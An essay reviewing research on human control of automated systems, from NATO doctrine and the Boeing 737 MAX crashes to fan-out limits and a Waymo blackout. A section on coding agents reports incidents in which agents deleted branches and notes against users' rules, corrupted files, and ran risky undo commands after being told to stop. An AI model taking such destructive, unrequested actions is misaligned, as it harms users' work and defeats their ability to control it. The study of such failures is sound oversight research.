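Boardman and McNeish have since filled the same grid with examples from NATO's work. For deployment, they list legal advice to commanders, checks that people are following procedures, and rapid retesting of retrained or adapted systems. These would help, but none is an outside check.

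### Moving control to an earlier stage or a higher level

If people cannot control a machine while it acts, they have to control it at another time or by other means. *Human Systems Integration for Meaningful Human Control Over AI-Based Systems* (December 2025), the final report of the NATO research group HFM-330, classifies control by when people exercise it, who exercises it and what they act on.

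Control can be exercised in real time, while the machine is working, or prior to that. It is direct if someone changes what the machine itself does, and indirect if someone changes the circumstances in which it works. It can also be held by one person or distributed among many. These distinctions are independent of each other. An operator who aborts a drone's attack has real-time, direct control. An engineer who programs the drone never to enter a town has prior, direct control. A commander who keeps the drones on the ground until the town is empty has prior, indirect control. In the F-16 strike, the pilot alone had real-time control over the release of the bomb, but most of the control that shaped the attack was prior and distributed.

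Boardman and McNeish stress that prior control is demanding because the people who exercise it have to foresee the legal and moral problems that may come up. For example, a planner who approves an autonomous attack on a parked convoy has to plan for the possibility that an ambulance will stop beside it. Boardman and McNeish add that prior control makes it more important to consider the many people who make decisions over a system's life and to establish which of them is accountable.

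Boardman and McNeish also warn that people may control every system individually and still lose control of the systems' joint behaviour. *Holistic bow-tie model of meaningful human control over effective systems* (Flemisch, Baltzer and colleagues, 2024) describes a civilian example from the stock market. On 6 May 2010, many automated trading programs, together with other factors, caused a "flash crash". The programs traded too fast for people to manage. A firm could do little by supervising its own program more carefully, because the trouble came from many programs at once. The remedy was extra regulation of the market from a level above the firms.

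The bow-tie model maps such levels. It has meaningful human control at its centre and connects the small system of a person and a machine to successively larger ones: systems of systems, organisations, societies and the global environment. Flemisch and colleagues want designers to balance the local view against the global one. For instance, an engineer who improves a drone's display should also ask whether the organisation gives the operator authority to act on what the display shows.

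The HFM-330 report uses the model to show how different ways of securing control relate to each other. It presents 17 methods, ranging from design guidelines to measures of situational awareness and training for organisations, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *NATO report on human control in military AI*. The group concluded that no solution works everywhere, and it hopes that further research will make its methods practical. GovConExec's *NATO Report Examines Meaningful Human Control in Military AI Systems* (2026) describes a version of the model in which the larger levels extend to Earth and space. A model this broad makes it hard to overlook a level, but it does not show an army which of the 17 methods to fund first.

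### Procurement, doctrine and new units

Armies settle much of their prior control over a machine when they buy it. AutoPractices' *Toolkit of best practices to strengthen human agency across the AI lifecycle* divides the life of a military AI system into nine stages, and procurement is a separate stage well before operator training. If the contract for a drone does not require a usable record of the drone's decisions, the officer who later writes the after-action report will be unable to explain why the drone attacked a certain vehicle. Verdiesen and colleagues call this a technical accountability gap, and better training for the officer would not close it.

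In the 2026 budget year, the Pentagon's dedicated portfolio for autonomy and AI came to $13.4 billion, equal to about a fifth of its whole information technology budget. Lugo and Davis (2026) report these figures in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, which examines the Software Acquisition Pathway, the Pentagon's main procedure for buying software. They invented two programmes, one for an AI system and one for conventional software, and traced both through the documents and decisions that the procedure requires at the planning stage. At each point they asked whether official guidance gave explicit, partial or no support for what the programme needed.

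The procedure handled cybersecurity and delivery in small increments well. It was weaker on training data, on tracing how a model was developed, and on deciding when a model's performance has dropped enough to require retraining. Guidance on human oversight is scattered across supplementary documents and is not built into the documents and reviews that programme offices work with. Some of the material that the offices must consult is mandatory and some is only advisory. Lugo and Davis conclude that offices have to rely on their own, inconsistent interpretations, and recommend a special branch of the procedure for AI.

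Their study analyses documents, so it cannot show what real programme offices do, and a conscientious office could find the guidance and follow it. But an office short of time will probably attend first to what the next review requires, which puts human oversight at a disadvantage even if everyone involved supports it.

After buying a machine, an army has to fit it into its doctrine, the principles and procedures that guide its operations. This can happen with little debate because the targeting process already includes a step in which a weapon travels to a target, and an autonomous weapon can replace an F-16 in that step. The earlier steps may look the same on paper, even though headquarters now approves a kind of target instead of a particular building.

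Organisations sometimes restructure to suit autonomous machines. On 30 September 2026 the US Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to speed the adoption of autonomous and robotic equipment across the armed forces. According to *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026), the command is to have "service-like authorities", powers resembling those of a branch such as the Army or Navy. Hegseth wants to "fuse procurement with operations" and to move decisions and money closer to front-line units. Each military department will also create career paths for specialists in autonomous warfare. An interim team, Project Agincourt, is preparing for the new command.

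The team's leaders issued a one-page memo on 30 November, and *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported it two days later. The memo set deadlines of 4 December for directing the services on the new career fields and 31 December for conferring with Congress about the command's powers. The Pentagon is to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January 2027, and the command should begin operating by 1 October 2027. A new command of this kind needs authorisation from Congress, but according to the memo, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if no legislation comes. The approved mission is to build and sustain cheap unmanned systems quickly and in large numbers. It does not mention human control, though one sentence in a short memo is weak evidence of how the command will behave.

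The command could strengthen control by making one headquarters responsible for both buying drones and fighting with them. At present the people who buy a drone may never hear how it failed, whereas a combined headquarters could correct a fault within weeks. But separate offices can check each other. A buyer who answers to the same commander as the units waiting for the drones will find it harder to reject a batch that operators cannot reliably stop.

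### Whether anyone holds the whole

An obvious objection to distributed control is that everyone can say someone else was responsible. Suppose headquarters approves a compound as a target, and families move in the next day. The intelligence personnel and lawyers who would have recognised the problem have moved on to other targets. The pilot could still hold back the bomb, but he cannot see the families through the cloud. The families die even though everyone has done their job properly. The outcome can be even worse when information gets lost between units.

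Ekelhof can reply that no single operator ever held all the control. She is right, and this is a good answer to anyone who demands that the person at the trigger understand and decide everything, because many crewed aircraft would fail that test. But it does not show that distributed control is good enough. Air forces have worked this way for decades, which would not make the families in the compound any safer. Ekelhof herself questions the common assumption that people exercise meaningful control in today's operations. She would keep meaningful control as a threshold for acceptable conduct, provided that it applies to the whole process.

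The reply also omits a difference between the two kinds of weapon. In the F-16 strike, people made every important decision between them, though no one person made them all. They decided that this compound was a lawful target, that these bombs suited it and that the risk to civilians was low. When a commander sends an autonomous weapon to find armoured vehicles, people decide on the type of target and the area, but nobody decides on the particular vehicle. Sharing control among more people does not supply that missing decision. Tight limits may make up for its absence on a stretch of open sea without civilian ships, but they are much less likely to do so in a town.

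Verdiesen and colleagues quote the political theorist Robert Goodin, whose account of responsibility suggests what distributed control needs. Someone responsible for a result must make sure a process exists to bring it about, check from time to time that the process is working, and change it if it is not. They can delegate the tasks but not this supervision. In the F-16 strike, the job would most naturally fall to the commander who approved the target, who would have to make sure that somebody was still watching the compound after the approval and could call the aircraft back. With an autonomous weapon that nobody can recall, the commander would have to establish before launch what the weapon will do if it meets an ambulance, and refuse to launch it if nobody can say. If no one has both this duty and the power to carry it out, the objection succeeds, however many people took part in the decision.

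## Why do people lose track of what an automated system is doing?

People who supervise an automated system have to notice when it goes wrong and then take over. Both tasks get harder as the system gets better, because a person who rarely has to act pays less attention, has less up-to-date knowledge of the system and gets less practice. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) gave the classic explanation, drawing on chemical plants, power stations and aircraft cockpits.

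### The ironies of automation

Designers who think operators are unreliable will try to remove them from the system, but still have to leave them the cases the machine cannot handle, often with little thought about how to help. Automating the easier work makes these cases more difficult, because operators get less practice and know less about what the system is doing. Suppose a controller keeps a chemical plant at the right temperature for eleven months, and then a pump fails in a way the controller cannot handle. The operator who steps in has not adjusted the temperature by hand for most of a year, knows only roughly what the plant was doing before the pump failed, and faces harder conditions than the controller ever did.

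Bainbridge thought monitoring was an even stranger job to give a person, and called it "an impossible task". A company installs an automatic controller because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that it is doing the job well. A computer can weigh more factors than a person, and faster, so the operator can't check in real time that it is following its rules, and can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. But if the company automated the decisions because human judgement was not good enough, it is unclear what the operator should judge them by.

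That is too strong as a general claim, because a passenger who could not plan a route can still see that the car is heading for a wall. The argument is strongest when a bad decision looks like a good one until much later, as in a slow chemical reaction. Bainbridge argued from earlier studies and cases she knew rather than from an experiment of her own, and later researchers had to measure how large the effects are.

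### Fading attention and complacency

Bainbridge cites vigilance experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happened. Plants therefore use alarms to catch rare faults, but then somebody has to notice when an alarm has stopped working. Some managers make operators write down readings at intervals to keep them alert, but Bainbridge observed that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

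Complacency has a different cause. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) studied it by having 40 people fly a simulated aircraft on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. The participants steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. They also had to catch the malfunctions that the routine missed. The share of malfunctions the routine caught was constant for some participants, either high or low, and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others.

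After about 20 minutes, the people whose routine had constant reliability were substantially worse than the others at detecting its failures. But when monitoring was the only task, people detected failures very efficiently regardless of the routine's reliability.

The result for monitoring alone suggests that participants neglected the automated task because they had two others to do by hand, not simply because they were bored. This is a fairly sensible way to divide one's attention if the machine seems to be working well. The result also suggests that employers could reduce complacency by giving the person who monitors the system less to do, but few will want to, since freeing people for other work is a common reason for automating.

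The experiment does not refute the half-hour limit. To compare detection in ten-minute blocks, the researchers had to produce malfunctions much more often than they occur in a well-run power station, so participants always had something to look for. Monitoring is harder for someone who waits months for a single fault.

### Losing the current picture

An operator who pays attention may still not know enough to take over. According to Bainbridge, skilled operators who run a plant by hand mostly remember conclusions rather than raw readings, such as that the pressure will peak in ten minutes and that they will then need to open a certain valve. These conclusions take time to build up, so manual operators would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has to take over suddenly from a machine does not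 have this time to prepare.

An automated system can also hide a fault by compensating for it. Suppose the tank from the earlier example springs a leak while an automatic controller is holding its level. As the leak grows, the controller opens the inlet valve further, and the gauge keeps showing a normal reading. The level begins to fall only when the valve is fully open and the controller can no longer compensate. Someone filling the tank by hand would have noticed that they had to keep opening the valve further.

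This matters more when things go wrong quickly. If the plant can safely wait several minutes, the operator has time to work out what is happening. Bainbridge thought that only a reliable automatic response could handle failures that develop within a few seconds. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, they should not build the process. Between these extremes, operators can "buy time" with responses they have practised until they no longer need to think about them.

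In the 1990s, Mica Endsley, who defined the three levels of situational awareness, and a colleague tested the effect of passive watching. They gave people an expert system, a program that advised on or took over the decisions in a navigation task, and then made it fail. People who had been less aware of the situation took longer to decide what to do after the failure. The amount of control participants had kept while the program was working strongly affected how much awareness they lost.

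Researchers then hoped that an intermediate level of automation would keep people involved without giving up the benefits of automation. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) compared a range of levels on a simulated control task. The results did not fit the theory neatly, because awareness tended to rise with automation. People may have more time to look around when a machine does more of the work, though they might not use that time to look at the right things.

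Research on driving has produced similar disagreements. Partial automation steers and controls the car's speed while the driver remains responsible for watching the road. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) reports that some studies found an unsuitable level of mental workload in drivers using it, while others found about the same workload as in manual driving. Some studies also recorded a marked increase in glances away from the road, but those findings are mixed too.

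### Losing the skill

Even an operator who knows exactly what the plant is doing may no longer be able to control it well. Bainbridge describes how operators move a process to a new level, such as a higher temperature. An experienced operator makes a few well-timed adjustments and the temperature rises smoothly and stays there, while an inexperienced one overshoots and then overcorrects, so the temperature swings around the target. Judging the timing and size of adjustments is among the first skills people lose without practice, so an expert who has spent years monitoring may control the plant like a beginner.

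The loss of skill also makes diagnosis harder. If the temperature swings after an operator takes over, the cause may be the fault in the plant or the operator's own clumsy corrections. Experts can tell these apart more easily because their corrections rarely cause swings. An operator who is out of practice has to deal with the fault and the swings from their own corrections at the same time, in an emergency that requires more skill than usual.

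Knowledge also fades without use, and people learn how a process behaves mainly by acting on it and seeing what happens. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on supervisors who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation would never acquire these skills. Simulators can preserve some of these skills, but no one can simulate an unforeseen fault. The most reliable systems may therefore need the most spending on training, although their managers can see the least reason for it.

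Operators may understand better than their employers that monitoring alone doesn't maintain their skills. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present at night because the operators would otherwise switch the process to manual. She related this to how much skill matters to the people who have it. Operators who know how to take over can feel able to handle the responsibility, whereas those who only monitor have a boring job with a great deal of responsibility and no way to keep up the skills it requires.

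Short experiments cannot measure this kind of loss, because a participant who controls a simulated process for an hour has hardly had time to acquire a skill, let alone lose it over ten years.

### Does more automation make failures worse?

If these mechanisms are general, more automation should improve results while the machine works and make them worse when it fails. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, after the saying "the higher the trees are, the harder they fall". Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues explain the name in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* ("DOA" means degree of automation). They had tested the idea in a meta-analysis of 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation.

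The experiments used such different tasks that the researchers could not average the scores. They ranked the versions within each experiment by how much they automated, ranked the results, and calculated how closely the two rankings agreed. Their measure, Kendall's tau, is +1 when the rankings agree perfectly, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and 0 when they are unrelated.

| What happened with more automation | Experiments with data | Average tau |
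|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after the automation broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situational awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |

Automation's benefit in routine work is clearer than its harm after a breakdown. People's awareness fell with automation in five experiments, stayed about the same in four and rose in two.

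The trade-off seemed much steeper in the six experiments that compared automation that only analyses information with automation that also selects an action. The average for manual performance after a breakdown was −0.90. It makes sense that people who still choose each action stay better prepared to act alone. But only two of the six supplied data on manual performance, so the figure is weak support for a rule about where designers should stop automating.

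Most of the 18 experiments used students, and this became the main point of dispute. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) had crews of licensed nuclear operators carry out realistic procedures in a full simulator of a power plant's control room, with different amounts of help from a computerised system. Awareness increased with the degree of automation, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts. The expected effects on workload and on performance after a failure did not appear.

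Jamieson and Skraaning argued in an earlier exchange that simple and complex technologies differ in kind. On this view, a power plant behaves in ways that nobody can deduce from its parts, and results from simple laboratory tasks are a poor guide to it.

Wickens and his colleagues replied that the nuclear study had not tested their claim. A valve in the plant had failed, while the computerised system went on working. A system that helps people to manage faults and does not itself fail might well help more when it does more. The study also did not measure routine performance, so it could not show a trade-off between performance in routine work and performance during failures. With only eight crews, it could easily have missed a real difference. The operators' ratings of how far "out of the loop" they felt did fit the lumberjack effect.

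They also objected that the study measured awareness by asking operators which readings were important. An operator can know that a valve's position is important without knowing whether the valve is open.

Most of these objections are sound. The small number of crews can explain why the study found no harm after failures, but not why measured awareness went up, so the reply to that result depends on the criticism of the measure. Every scenario also included a faulty valve, so after the first one the crews had reason to expect another. Still, stuck valves are a real problem for operators, and a study that found no harm from automation when a valve stuck is useful to anyone running a plant.

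Wickens and his colleagues acknowledge that the meta-analysis lacked experienced operators in realistic settings, and they leave the question open for studies that include them. They note that aviation accident reports often point to the same problems. Those reports can show that experts lose track of automation, but not how often more automation causes this, because they leave out flights on which the crew took over without trouble.

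### Confusion about modes

Many automated systems have several modes, and the same input can have different effects in each. Even an alert, skilled person can give the wrong command if they are mistaken about which mode the machine is in.

Endsley lists the 1992 crash of an Airbus A320 near Strasbourg as a possible example. The crew may have entered a descent rate of 3,300 feet per minute when they meant an angle of 3.3 degrees. At an approach speed of 150 knots, a 3.3-degree descent is roughly 900 feet per minute, so the aircraft would have come down almost four times as fast as they intended. She also lists the 1989 crash of a USAir Boeing 737 on take-off at LaGuardia, after the autothrottle, which controls engine power, was accidentally disarmed. The rudder was also out of position, so confusion about the autothrottle was at most part of the cause.

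Paying more attention does not necessarily solve this problem. A pilot who believes the machine is in angle mode may read "3.3" on the display and take it as confirmation. To detect the mistake, the pilot has to check which mode is active or notice that the aircraft is descending too quickly.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX 8 involved an automatic function that was missing from the pilots' manual. The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and in some conditions they tended to push the nose up. Boeing added a function called MCAS (the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) to counteract this. It moved the stabiliser, the horizontal surface at the tail, to bring the nose down.

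*Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, describes the original design of MCAS, the Boeing 737 MAX system that automatically pushed the plane's nose down. MCAS came on only when pilots were flying by hand with the wing flaps retracted and a sensor indicated that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the sensor reading stayed high, MCAS would act again five seconds later.

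On 29 October 2018, one of the two angle-of-attack sensors on Lion Air flight 610 was reading about 20 degrees higher than the other. As the aircraft left the runway in Jakarta, the captain's control column began to shake, the usual warning of a stall. The speed and altitude readings on the two sides of the cockpit disagreed. After the crew retracted the flaps, the stabiliser moved the nose down for ten seconds. The pilots brought the nose back up, and five seconds later the stabiliser moved it down again. This happened more than 20 times in the final minutes, and the crew fully countered all but the last few movements. All 189 people on board died.

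According to PBS's *Inadequate training contributed to Boeing crash in Indonesia, report finds*, the head of Indonesia's transport safety committee said that neither the flight manual nor the crew's training had included information about MCAS. Boeing expected that, even without this information, pilots would notice the stabiliser moving, whatever the cause, and follow the standard procedure for a runaway stabiliser, which includes switching off its electric motor.

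A different Lion Air crew had done roughly this on the aircraft's previous flight, with the same faulty reading. After the stabiliser had moved several times, they noticed that the aircraft was adjusting it by itself, and the captain turned off the motor. He turned it back on, the problem returned, and he turned it off again and continued to the destination. A crew could therefore survive without knowing about MCAS, but they needed time to recognise the problem, and Boeing's safety assessment had allowed very little.

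The assessment assumed that pilots would take "immediate action" to relieve the forces on the controls, so the official guidance treated these forces as lasting no significant time. Boeing also assumed that pilots would recognise continuous nose-down movement as a runaway stabiliser. But MCAS stopped moving the stabiliser when the pilots used their switches and then started again, which may have made the fault harder to recognise.

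Boeing checked its assumptions about pilots' responses in a simulator, but it simulated only the stabiliser's movement and not the faulty sensor that could cause it. The test pilots therefore did not also have to deal with a shaking control column and conflicting instruments. Based on these assumptions, Boeing classified an unwanted activation of MCAS as "major", two levels below "catastrophic". The NTSB found that the pilots' responses on the two accident flights and on Lion Air's previous flight all differed from what Boeing had assumed.

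The second crash, of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 on 10 March 2019, killed all 157 people on board and shows that recognising the right procedure may not be enough. After two automatic nose-down movements, the crew discussed the switches that cut off the motor, and the flight data suggest that they used them. By then the stabiliser was holding the nose down, and the pilots had to keep pulling on the column to stay level. About 32 seconds before impact, the recorder registered two brief electric adjustments, which suggests that the motor was back on. Five seconds later the stabiliser moved the nose down again.

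Both crews were paying attention. They were flying by hand and working hard when they lost control to automation they had not chosen to turn on. Better vigilance would have been a poor remedy for a gap in the manual and a system that relied on a single sensor.

*Lion Air Flight 610* (Molloy, 2019) reports that the final Indonesian investigation found nine contributing factors and concluded that Boeing's part alone would not have caused the accident. Boeing changed MCAS as well as the training. It says that MCAS now acts only when both sensors agree, responds only once to a wrong reading, and never moves the stabiliser further than pilots can override with the control column.

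### Supervising coding agents

Coding agents are AI programs that edit files and run commands on a user's behalf. Users usually let them work for a while without approving each step, and rely on some limit to prevent damage. *Losing and Reclaiming Control* (Yan, 2026) studies what happens when that limit fails, based on 30 incidents that Yan reconstructed from public reports about Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI.

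Only three incidents involved a technical control that failed even though the user had understood it correctly. In one, a Gemini user wrote rules forbidding dangerous commands and confirmed that 14 of them were active, but the agent still twice deleted a branch (a separate line of work in a project). In 17 incidents, the control worked as built, but the user could not see what it covered or which part of the agent enforced it. One Claude Code user kept safety rules in a project's subfolders, but the agent loaded them only when it opened files with a particular tool, and it was using other commands to edit. It corrupted a file, and the damage spread to the backups before the user noticed days later.

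Some of these cases resemble mode confusion in aircraft. A "demo mode" intended for screen sharing turned off a user's permissions for three days, during which the tool's own diagnostic check reported no problem. Others have no good equivalent in a cockpit, because a pilot's switch does not depend on how software interprets written text. In five incidents, people treated a written instruction as if the software enforced it. One user told an agent to leave recent files alone and to show a list before deleting anything, but it deleted thousands of current notes. The instruction had no punctuation, so the agent may have misread it.

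Sixteen users noticed the problem only after damage had occurred, nine noticed during the action, and five noticed after the action but before it had further effects. Nobody reported noticing before the action began, but Yan included only incidents in which the agent's action, or a change in its control state, had real consequences. A user who spotted the danger and prevented it would usually have had no incident to report.

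The sample also favours well-documented cases, and one person categorised them all, so the counts do not show how common each problem is. Most of the users were experienced developers with access to logs and often to the agent's source code, so the problems can affect people with technical knowledge.

Users who noticed a problem could not always regain control. They contained it fully in six incidents and partly in eight. One user typed "STOP" when Gemini began making unrequested edits. The agent stopped editing, then tried to undo its changes with a command that can erase unsaved work, without checking whether there was any. Another user returned to Codex after two restarts and found an old checkpoint where the latest conversation had been, with a button marked "Continue". The user had already finished the work after that checkpoint and did not press the button because they could not tell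 whether it would repeat that work.

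## How many systems can one person supervise, and how fast?

Supervising one machine well is already hard, and employers usually hope that one person can supervise several. Whether this works depends on how much time and attention the person has and how much each machine needs.

### Neglect time and interaction time

*Neglect time* is how long a machine works acceptably with nobody attending to it. *Interaction time* is how long a person needs to get it working acceptably again. Olsen and Goodrich's *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* illustrates both with a simple robot that has to cross a field of trees and rocks. The user gives it a compass direction, and it drives until it meets an obstacle, then stops. Its neglect time is how long it drives before stopping. The interaction time is how long the user needs to see where the robot is and choose a new direction. Neglect time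 depends on the surroundings as well as the robot, because the robot stops more often when there are more trees.

A machine takes up a share of the person's time equal to IT / (NT + IT), where NT is neglect time and IT is interaction time. Fan-out (FO), the number of machines one person can supervise before some of them go unattended, is the number of such shares that fit into the person's whole time:

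FO = (NT + IT) / IT = NT / IT + 1

Suppose a drone can fly for 90 seconds unattended and then needs 30 seconds of attention. It takes up a quarter of the operator's time, so the fan-out is 90/30 + 1 = 4.

The formula suggests that designers should lengthen neglect time or shorten interaction time, but improving one can worsen the other. Olsen and Goodrich imagine a robot that takes its instructions in formal logic. It might work alone for a long time, but the user could spend so long writing the instructions that the gain disappears.

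### Time spent waiting

A fan-out of four assumes that the drones need help in perfect rotation. In practice, two may need it at once. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, point out that people solve complex problems one at a time, so the second drone has to wait. A drone also waits if the operator has not noticed that it needs help. They therefore add waiting time (WT) to the formula:

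FO = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

If each drone in the example waits 15 seconds for attention, the fan-out falls to 90/45 + 1 = 3.

Cummings and Mitchell studied the effect of waiting in an experiment with 12 people, most of whom had military or flying experience. Each person supervised four simulated drones attacking air defences in two half-hour sessions, one with seven unexpected changes of plan and one with 13. In the busier session, including waiting time in the calculation lowered the predicted number of drones one person could supervise by between 36 and 67 per cent, depending on the software.

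Drones waited an average of 264 seconds because the operator had not realised that anything was wrong, and only 35 seconds in a queue while the operator dealt with another drone. Some operators forgot to fire and left a drone circling, and others let one fly into a danger area.

Even in the most automated version, where the software armed and fired the weapons unless the operator vetoed it within 30 seconds, waiting reduced predicted capacity by 36 per cent. Another version warned of busy periods ahead and recommended schedule changes, but its users became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they neglected drones that needed help immediately. Only three people used each version, so the differences between versions are uncertain.

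Cummings and Mitchell offer their formula as an upper limit rather than a forecast. In *Fan-Out Revisited* (2025), Perkins, Johnson and colleagues found that the two most common fan-out models overestimate how many robots people manage. One reason is that people misjudge how long a robot can work alone, so they waste time checking it if they trust it too little and may leave it idle if they trust it too much.

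### Why averages mislead

Fan-out is an average, but a supervisor also has to handle the busiest few minutes. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) measured how much human help a single robot needed while learning four tasks, and used this to estimate that ten such robots would keep one operator busy for 8.5 to 31 per cent of the time. The paper acknowledges that these averages do not bound how many robots might need help at once or how long they would wait.

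A hypothetical company runs 100 driverless vehicles with three remote helpers. Each vehicle normally needs one minute of help after every 100 minutes of driving, but during a disturbance, every vehicle needs a minute of help after only five minutes.

| Invented figures | Normal day | Disturbance |
|---|---|---|
| Driving time between requests | 100 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Requests per minute at the start | 1 | 20 |
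| Requests three helpers can answer per minute | 3 | 3 |
| Fan-out per helper, without waiting | 101 | 6 |
| Vehicles three helpers can keep going | 303 | 18 |

On a normal day, the helpers are busy a third of the time. If requests are independent, standard queueing theory predicts that about one in eleven has to wait. During the disturbance, a queue forms immediately, and more than half the fleet has stopped within five minutes. The queue eventually levels off because stopped vehicles send no new requests. By then, 15 vehicles are driving, helpers are assisting three, and 82 are waiting, each for about 27 minutes.

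Although the company had planned for requests that arrive independently, the disturbance affected every vehicle at once. It could hire more helpers, but it would need about 17, all working without a break, to keep up. On a normal day they would have nothing to do about 94 per cent of the time, and people who rarely have to act lose attention and skill.

### The San Francisco power cut

Something similar happened on 20 December 2025, when a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo designed its driverless taxis to treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but a car sometimes asks a remote assistant to confirm that it may proceed, and waits for the answer. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in these requests created a backlog and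 added to congestion. The company had introduced the confirmations as a precaution when it was starting out, and said it was now adapting them to its current scale.

Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission in a filing that requests began to rise well above normal at about 5 pm and that it suspended its service at about 5:55 pm. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Over 96 per cent of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself. Some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion, so the total overstates the effect of the backlog. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported that Waymo had at first refused to give the number, citing trade secrets.

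The filing says that the cars had no notable trouble with dark signals in the first hours. City records show some trouble with the cars before 5 pm, though not necessarily because of the signals. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) reports that firefighters arriving at the substation at 2:20 pm found a Waymo car blocking traffic and had to move it. Incident reports peaked between 6 and 8 pm, after the company had suspended service, so ending rides did not clear the streets quickly.

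Emergency services also had to wait. Dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one call lasted 53 minutes, most of it on hold. A stopped car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. According to the county transportation authority, SFCTA, Waymo declined at a city hearing in March 2026 to disclose how many remote operators it had for its fleet, so outsiders cannot work out how close to its limit the company normally operates.

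Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests. Waymo can also mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there send fewer requests. This lengthens neglect time instead of adding helpers, which is reasonable if the cars can cross dark junctions safely unaided. The 7,000 crossings are some evidence that they can, though Waymo does not say how many of them a person had confirmed. Sending fewer requests also removes some human checks when the streets are most chaotic. *Cooperative Queuing Policies for Effective Human-Multi-Robot Interaction* (2018) describes a similar trade-off, in which robots decide whether a problem is worth interrupting the operator for.

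Waymo told the commission that the episode raised no safety or reliability issues that its rule-making needed to address. San Francisco asked for mandatory emergency plans that grow with a company's fleet. Missy Cummings, who co-wrote the waiting-time formula, also saw a need to regulate remote assistance, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025).

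The city's request became more pressing after Waymo cars were caught in gridlock on 4 July 2026. ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026) reported that the mayor then asked the state for standards covering major events and emergencies. Later that month, *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos* (Pho, 2026) described proposed federal standards to stop robotaxis from blocking first responders. In November, California ordered Waymo off its freeways, which KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026) links to construction zones rather than power cuts.

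### One commander and a hundred robots

The fan-out formula treats each machine as a separate job, but robots in a swarm coordinate with each other, so one person can give orders to whole groups. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) studied this in a US military research exercise in November 2021. A commander wearing a virtual-reality headset chose a tactic, such as surveying a building, and software could pick suitable ground robots and drones nearby.

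Adams and her colleagues estimated the commanders' workload from measurements such as heart rate and speech. Only 3.2 per cent of 12,181 estimates indicated overload. The longest unbroken overload, just over four minutes, came while the communications network was failing and the commander was trying to direct only 30 simulated vehicles. About half an hour later, the same commander was directing more than 100 with a mostly normal workload. Technical problems seem to have mattered more than the number of vehicles. Later in that shift, drones began falling in high wind, and the commander could not order the rest to return until the display was receiving their data again.

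The researchers answer the question in their title with a firm yes, but that answer needs qualification. The study had only two commanders, both of whom had worked on the project for four years, and other people acted as safety spotters and changed batteries. The researchers could not measure visual workload, so they estimated it with a model. Their assessments of effort and mission success do not show whether a commander would notice one robot doing something wrong. Group size also still matters when one person controls robots as a group, since *From One to Many* (2024) found that larger active groups were associated with higher mental load.

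In *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, a review of research on people working with drone swarms, Longo (2026) argues that people should control the mission's purpose, its limits, morally important classifications and the review afterwards. They do not have to direct every drone to be in control. After an earthquake, for example, drones could search and map by themselves while people decided whom to rescue first.

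Those people would still depend on the swarm's data. Longo cites a test in which drones failed to estimate a person's heart rate in a third of recordings. A commander who saw only a coloured icon for each casualty would not know which readings to doubt, so Longo recommends that displays show uncertainty. The commander would then make better decisions but could deal with fewer casualties, because examining doubtful readings takes time.

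Some researchers propose monitoring operators' brain activity or heart rate and giving the swarm more autonomy when they seem overloaded. Longo warns that operators may not understand why the level of autonomy has changed. They would also have to work this out while already struggling.

### When people are too slow

To stop a harmful action, a person must notice the problem, get to it, decide what to do and act before the harm is done. If these steps together take longer than the time available, live supervision is impossible.

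Suppose a ship detects missiles 12 kilometres away, flying at 300 metres per second, so they will arrive in 40 seconds. An officer who needs ten seconds to judge each missile can deal with at most four that arrive together, even if the ship's gun needs no time. If the missiles fly three times as fast, she has about 13 seconds and can deal with only one. These figures are invented, but they show that more missiles and faster missiles both leave her less time for each one. Adding officers would help with the number of missiles, but not with a missile that leaves only five seconds, because every officer needs ten.

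This is why crews switch guns like the Phalanx to automatic, which leaves them only prior control over whether the gun fires at a particular missile. They may still have live control at a higher level, since they can switch the gun off before the next attack. If an enemy jams the link to a distant drone, its operator loses this higher-level live control too.

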